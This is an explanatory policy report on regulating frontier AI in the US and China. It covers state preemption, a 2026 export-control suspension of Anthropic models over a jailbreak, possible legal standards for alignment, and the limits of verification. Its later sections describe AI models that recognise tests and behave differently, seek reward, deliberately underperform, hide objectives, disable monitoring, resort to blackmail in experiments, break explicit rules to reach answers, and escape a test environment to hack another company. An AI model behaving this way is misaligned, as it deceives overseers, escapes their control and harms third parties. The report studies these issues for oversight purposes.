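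Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds.

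The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI regulations. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force can argue that a state law is illegal, that existing federal regulations override it, or that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Creating the task force did not displace any state law, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) explains, and the administration still has to persuade courts.

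Developers can challenge a state AI law on interstate commerce grounds even without a federal AI statute, because courts read the Constitution as limiting the burdens that states may place on interstate trade. xAI objected that Colorado's act covered any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. In its proposals for federal legislation, the White House has made the broader claim that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

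A 2023 Supreme Court decision weakens this argument. The court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. If California can set conditions on how out-of-state farmers raise pigs for pork sold in California, it has a good case for setting conditions on the AI models offered to its residents.

The administration has also used political pressure. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law based on notices, while the suits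 from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

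The FRONTIER Act would provide the statute these efforts lack. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws to developers, regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety acts as targets, but the bill does not define which obligations count as "new".

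Section 9(b) might still leave room for some state alignment mandates. It would block a state licensing scheme, because its auditing category includes any required approval before release. But a simple ban on releasing a dangerously misaligned model falls outside its disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting categories. If New York revived the ban it dropped from the RAISE Act, a developer challenging it might have to persuade a court that it conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole.

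Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, objects to the bill's timing. It argues that the bill would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. The bill would also give large developers at least a year to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. ARI adds that the preemption clause has no expiry date. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

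On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed a federal floor instead, which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect the public more than the federal act does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the change and that Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves the proposal's chances, but President Trump could still veto it.

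Someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Deadlines for reporting incidents are easy to compare, but the decision is harder when one law covers more companies and the other requires more of each. For example, the Illinois audit applies to more companies than the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess, but the verifiers would ask more of each one.

The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's association estimates that preempting state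 AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The argument about inconsistency is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the three state acts share most of their wording and place their heavier duties on large companies.

All three state acts already provide for a federal standard through equivalence clauses, which let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal requirements that are at least as strict (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). Once a state agency designates a qualifying federal law, regulation or guidance document, a developer can file a declaration that it will follow the federal version. Breaking the federal rule then also violates state law. The clauses in California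 and New York cover only incident reporting, while the one in Illinois also covers safety frameworks and audits.

These clauses could make federal guidance enforceable even if the federal government attached no penalties to it. They may also make courts less likely to infer that a state act conflicts with federal law, but they would not protect a state act from an express ban such as section 9(b).

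### The June 2026 suspension

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to create a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the administration had postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

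The White House included a clause in its AI cybersecurity order saying that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing or approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release, and as creating substantial government machinery despite its voluntary form. The order provides for assessing models' cyber capabilities but not their alignment.

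Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by another route. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and had kept the related Mythos 5 under tighter restrictions. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model or to make it available to foreign nationals anywhere, including inside the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

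Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, including a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This type of letter lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a public rule. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

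The immediate dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to use Fable 5 to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described only a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

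The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who uses a model online never receives its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay also points out that the letter cited a provision about military intelligence users from certain countries but restricted all foreign nationals.

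The department could argue that online access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. He considers the order legally plausible, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. A user of the models sued on 23 June, arguing that remote access was not an export.

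The government and Anthropic ended the dispute by agreement. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. At about the same time, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing his company's customers.

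The executive order and the suspension are legally compatible. The order's disclaimer applies only to its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. But the suspension changed what "voluntary" meant in practice, because a developer deciding whether to give officials early access now knew that those officials might block its product if they were unhappy with it.

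The episode shows that Washington can stop a model within hours if the developer complies. Officials did not have to define alignment, set a test or show that the model had failed one. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export controls would also do little about a dangerous model that a company used only inside the United States, with American staff.

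Ordering a developer to build a better model is harder. Under a licence requirement, officials can refuse permission or attach conditions, but they still have to work out which conditions would make the model safe enough. The threat of suspension can still produce improvements, because a company has a strong incentive to fix whatever keeps its best product off the market. But the commitments Lutnick announced set no measurable standard for how the models should behave, and Anthropic obtained them through private negotiations that gave other developers little guidance.

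Anthropic had itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. The FRONTIER Act would partly create such a process. An emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, where a fix was possible, what the developer should do. The bill would also prevent federal officials, including the President, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, so a future administration might avoid the new procedure by citing that risk.

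## Can alignment be written as a legal standard?

Officials need a standard to judge a model by when they refuse it permission or attach conditions. Governments and legal scholars have proposed four main ones. A law can prescribe the values that a model's answers must respect, require AI systems to obey the law, hold developers to their own safety frameworks, or require that a model's benefits be weighed against its risks. All four would let through some misaligned systems whose developers had satisfied the wording of the standard.

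### Prescribed values

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", a phrase too general to test. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 specific risks in five groups. The eight risks under core socialist values include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading "false and harmful information". The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

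The standard also sets out how to test a model for these risks:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 marked by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

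The content test applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can't pass it by filtering out bad answers afterwards. The third test's questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass it with a model that declines to discuss politics at all. Developers also must not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

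These tests come close to an outcome duty to align a model with a set of values, but the pass marks leave large gaps. The main bank needs only 50 questions on each core-values risk, or 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could give unacceptable answers to every terrorism question and still score about 97.5% if its other answers were good. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each risk, or 4% of 500, so the same model could answer every terrorism question there and probably still reach the 95% mark.

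A developer can also train a model to pass the test. The standard's list of suitable training measures includes using a bank of risky test questions to optimize the model and then testing it again. This should improve the model's answers to similar questions, but it provides much less assurance about questions that nobody thought to include.

A model can fail this standard by serving its user well. For example, a student who asks for a frank history of a political scandal may want an answer that harms the national image. But an agent that ignored its instructions and hid that it had done so might pass, because the listed risks mainly concern the content of a model's output.

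The standard is formally a recommendation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explained that an earlier draft gave practical detail to the 2023 measures, which are binding. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the final version. CSET's translators write in a note on the Standardization Administration of China text that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers and how quickly they replace their models.

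The US federal government has prescribed values for the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality" by not manipulating their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). As an example of failure, the order describes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them.

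That example is easy to judge because the pictures were historically wrong. Neutrality is harder to judge on a question such as whether universities should consider race in admissions. People who disagree about the policy will often disagree about which answer is balanced, and the order names only one ideology to avoid. A company could also comply easily by disclosing a model's slant instead of removing it. The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them, and vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

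### Obedience to the law

A legislature could avoid choosing values by requiring AI systems to follow existing laws. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call this "law-following AI". According to *The Law-Following AI Framework*, their proposal would require developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally even when an illegal act would benefit their users. Developers would also need certification before deploying agents for high-risk uses, particularly in government.

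Most laws apply to people and companies, so a statute would have to state how they apply to software. Kolt and colleagues suggest designing systems to follow the rules that would bind a human in the same position. For example, an agent selling a product would not make fraudulent claims about it, even if fraud law did not apply to the agent itself. California and New York already use this approach in part of their definition of catastrophic risk.

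This standard could cover everyday misalignment that the catastrophic-risk laws do not. Boeglin applies it to an AI assistant booking a hotel. The law of agency requires an agent to be loyal to the person it acts for, so the assistant could not choose a worse room to earn the developer a higher commission. Criminal law would forbid it from blackmailing the hotelier or hacking the booking system for a cheaper rate, even if the user didn't mind.

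But requiring agents to follow the law leaves a lot to settle. If an agent runs on servers in Ireland and helps a user in Texas sell goods to a customer in France, someone has to decide which country's laws it must follow. Kolt and colleagues list this among several design decisions, along with which areas of law to include, how to interpret them and how much assurance of compliance to require. A developer left to make these decisions could choose whatever is most convenient. The level of assurance matters a great deal for widely used systems. If an agent had to act legally in only 99% of tasks, one that completed a million tasks a day could break the law in 10,000 of them and still meet the standard.

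Many offences also depend on what a person knew or intended, and Kolt and colleagues note that such concepts may not suit AI systems. A false claim about a product is usually fraud only if the seller knew it was false. A statute could define the offence only by what the AI agent did, but then it would treat an honest mistake like a lie.

Some misaligned behaviour is legal. An agent that deliberately did mediocre work, or gave up on a task without telling anyone, would often break no law. Obeying bad laws can also lead to misaligned behaviour. In a country where criticizing the government is a crime, a law-following agent would refuse to help critics. Kolt and colleagues rest their case mainly on the legitimacy of democratic lawmaking, and that argument has little force where the public has no say in the law.

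*The Law-Following AI Framework* raises a different objection, which it calls "performative compliance". An agent may learn to act lawfully during evaluation and behave differently once oversight weakens. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents used deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. The scenarios were artificial, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

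O'Keefe and colleagues propose remedies that include monitoring after release and a benchmark to detect agents whose lawfulness depends on the context. They accept that the problem affects every approach to alignment, not just theirs, and that current methods cannot reliably produce law-following systems. Their standard gives developers no new way to make an agent comply. The case for it is therefore strongest as a way to settle what an agent should do, since legislatures and courts have already answered many of those questions for people.

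### The developer's own framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A dispute in February 2026 suggested that violations are not easy to identify, even though the developer wrote the rules and should know what they mean.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and this was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations.

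The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke California's law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to keep models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, but OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

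OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. However, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards for internal use. It promised to clarify the framework in future versions.

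Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, it was unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test or settled threshold for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The system card contains some evidence that the model did have this ability. OpenAI wrote that its performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and government testers found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. Without a threshold,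 nobody could say whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards.

OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards might have applied even on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to have met the framework's requirements for internal deployment if they had applied.

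California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court has publicly decided which reading is right. The question came up again in July, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models apparently operated independently for days. Johnston said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

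Several experts also thought that the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, but noted that the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

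California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety promises, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also notes the company's October report that agents used internally had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. A court could decide whether the company endangered or misled the public without settling what "in conjunction with" means.

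The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why a developer might benefit from writing its framework loosely. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read an ambiguous law that imposes penalties in favor of the defendant, who is entitled to fair notice of what the law requires. Under SB 53, the developer writes the framework and is also the defendant if it is accused of violating it, so it could benefit from its own unclear wording. A legislature could change this by requiring courts to read ambiguous commitments against the developer.

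That would not help when a framework is clear but weak. A company that promises detailed tests and strict limits can break its word in many ways, but it is hard to show that a company broke a promise only to "consider" the risks. The standard can therefore penalize the company that promised more, even if its models are safer.

### Benefit against risk

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives text requires them to consider the probability and magnitude of both.

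A simple way to apply this is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, by the loss it would cause, *L*. The model passes if its expected benefits, *B*, are greater than the expected loss:

*B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 5% and fails if it is above. The first two rows of the table show results on either side of that threshold, and the other rows change different assumptions.

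| Benefits | Loss in a catastrophe | Probability | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 trillion | 1% | $20 billion | Pass |
| $100 billion | $2 trillion | 10% | $200 billion | Fail |
| $10 billion | $2 trillion | 1% | $20 billion | Fail |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Pass |

Competent experts could easily disagree about whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 1% or 10%. When regulators approve medicines, they weigh benefits against risks using data from clinical trials, but there are no comparable data on how often AI models cause catastrophes.

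The third row shows that the benefits can also be disputed. If the developer's previous model already provides $90 billion of the $100 billion, the new one adds only $10 billion and fails at a 1% risk. The bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds, and a developer would prefer to count them all.

In the fourth row, the model is certain to cause a catastrophe costing $1 billion and still passes, because its benefits are a hundred times greater. The bill does not require verifiers to use this formula, and a verifier could reasonably refuse to approve such a model. But the definition does not limit the harm that large enough benefits can justify, and it does not require the people who bear the risk to share in the benefits.

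The largest disasters are the hardest to price. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, human extinction would cost about $100 quadrillion, and a model worth $100 billion would fail the standard if its probability of causing extinction were above about one in a million. No existing test could distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, so the result would depend almost entirely on the verifier's judgment.

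The test is also weaker in one respect than the ordinary law of negligence. In a 1947 case about a sunken barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose the developer in the first row could halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $1 billion. The precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected losses, so the developer should take it under Hand's approach. But the model already passes under the FRONTIER Act's definition, and verifiers recommend only the corrections needed to reach an acceptable level, so they would not recommend this one.

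A developer could try to pass the test with a generous forecast of the benefits or a low estimate of the risk. It could also look for a sympathetic verifier, since it would choose which licensed verifier to hire. Different verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model because each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence. A Commerce Department official would have to find those benchmarks and methods adequate.

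The threat of losing their licence encourages verifiers to be cautious. If a model turned out to be inadequately protected, the verifier could defend its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. Verifiers therefore have a reason to report real weaknesses, but also to report every weakness they can think of, which could make the serious ones harder to spot.

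### Precision and judgment

None of these standards measures alignment directly. Consider again a model that sometimes switches off the software monitoring it:

| Standard | Would the model fail? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|
| China's values rule | Probably not, because the tests examine answers | Whoever marks the answers |
| US neutrality order | No, unless it also gives false or partisan answers | The agency buying the model |
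| Obedience to law | Probably, if a person doing the same would commit a computer crime | A certifier or court |
| Developer's own framework | Only if the framework forbids the behaviour or the model's release | The developer, then the Attorney General and a court |
| Benefit against risk | Only if the expected harm outweighs the benefits | A licensed verifier |

A legislature could add a specific rule against disabling monitoring software. That would be easier to enforce than any general standard of alignment, but a model could comply with it and still mislead the people reading the monitor's reports. Adding a rule against misleading them would raise the question of what counts as misleading.

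China's 90% pass mark is precise and therefore easy to check, but developers can easily game it by training their models for particular questions. The benefit-risk test is harder to game this way, and it can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee. But whoever estimates the risk decides the result, and a modest change in the estimate can reverse it.

Lawmakers could narrow that discretion by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe, for example by forbidding the release of any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing one. Developers would then have a clear limit that they could not exceed, however large the benefits. But someone would still have to estimate the probability, and developers would have a strong incentive to favour methods that produced low estimates.

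Until frontier AI has a record of accidents to draw on, who makes the estimate and who pays them may affect the outcome more than the wording of the standard does.

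## Can anyone verify that a system complies?

Most evidence of how a model behaves comes from tests. An outsider can check that a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. It is much harder to establish that a model that behaved well in those tests will also behave well in use.

### Why passing a test proves little

Tests cover a small sample of the situations a model will be used in. If a verifier runs 10,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that completes a million tasks a day could still misbehave about 300 times daily. Even this limited assurance requires the tests to resemble the tasks, and nobody can sample in advance what millions of users will ask for.

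More tests would help to catch rare failures, but not if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test, which followed a fixed driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. The software used signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position to run the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators had approved the cars for years. The discrepancy emerged after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of them on ordinary roads carrying measuring equipment.

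The same effect could make an AI model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *r* of tests. The failure rate in testing will be:

*q* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model violates a mandate 1% of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it always complies. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured violation rate is 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero, however many tests the verifier runs.

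The comparison with Volkswagen fails because its engineers wrote the software to cheat, whereas a model can learn a similar tendency in training without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's intent allowed prosecutors to charge the company with fraud, and outside researchers later found the relevant code. A model's developer may be as badly misled as the regulator, and no line of code contains the tendency. A law that punished only deliberate cheating would therefore not cover the model's behavior.

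The remedy is also harder to apply to AI. Regulators responded to the scandal by testing more cars on the road, where measuring the exhaust endangers nobody. An equivalent test for an AI agent would mean giving it real power over bank accounts or computer networks, where any serious misbehaviour would do real damage.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which records came from evaluations. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, chosen from a list of 20 because they best brought out that model's ability. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone.

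A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for its Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Haiku is smaller than Opus as well as older, so age does not explain the whole difference between them.

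Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how often models notice tests in practice, because a model that is busy with a task may never consider whether the task is real. But a model could also have hidden what it knew, and the experiment had no way to detect this. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. The style of the records also affected the ratings. Every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the writer accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

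Models also mention, without being asked, that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals), which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of such tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six, with a score above 0.7.

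Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. According to OpenAI, recognising a test has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. In several experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

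Evaluators have already turned down work because of this problem. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes what appears to be the same case, in which an outside evaluator refused to assess a frontier model that voiced suspicion of being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 4.6, and no American law required an outside assessment first. In May, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

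Developers can make tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write another, as researchers at OpenAI have proposed. This is the closest they can get to testing a model in real use without causing real harm. However, Li and colleagues found that conversations still carried traces of the original model even after they had replaced up to nine messages. An outside verifier would also need access to users' private conversations, which a developer may have good reasons to refuse.

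### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model can also pass a test because its training has taught it to produce what graders reward. Developers train models partly by having software grade the models' work and rewarding high marks. This may produce a model that pursues the developer's aims, or one that pursues high marks. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

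Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

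They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version responded far more to the grader's perceived preferences, even though its developers wanted the opposite each time. In another experiment, the researchers tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on neutral choices of coding style. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

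The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. But the o3 results come from versions without safety training, not the model that the public used. They also come mainly from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Their documents might also have favoured one side without their noticing.

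When told what a grader wanted, models sometimes recognized that they were being tested. GPT-5.5, given a choice between a grader's preferred coding style and a user's, treated the choice as a test and chose the user's. Changing a model's beliefs through training, as the researchers did, avoids some of this problem, but a verifier would need the developer to let it retrain copies of the model.

A reward-seeking model might treat a licensed verifier as another grader. If so, even perfect behavior during an assessment would give no assurance about how the model would behave after the verifier left.

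A model might also want approval only as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that pleases its grader to avoid being modified. If a regulator ordered a developer to retrain such a model, the model might behave as required during training without adopting the new goal.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and explicitly forbade it to reproduce code from memory. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A verifier who checked only the answers would have given the model credit for answers it reached by breaking the rules. Irregular advises operators to check a model's reasoning and whether it followed instructions, as well as its results.

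### What deeper access adds

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. One group of its researchers trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the software that grades answers, and trained it not to admit this. One of these invented flaws was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

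This is good evidence that access matters, but the exercise was easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers had planted the objective using documents that described it, so the teams could search the training data for clues. If a tendency arose by accident, there might be no such documents. The teams also had reason to suspect there was something to find. The exercise did not show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound model.

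Later exercises had mixed results. Anthropic built AI agents to audit the same model, and a single agent found the objective only 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The UK AI Security Institute ran a different game, in which one team built models that deliberately underperformed and another team could not reliably pick them out. Additional training brought out the models' hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, which made them look suspicious.

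Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for evaluators to have access to models' internals when they test for loss of control. It also proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version will not be enough to assess scheming. It has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it plans to conduct such assessments itself, but the o3 results support its argument. Researchers could see the growth in reward-seeking only because they could compare versions from different stages.

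### Safety cases and formal proof

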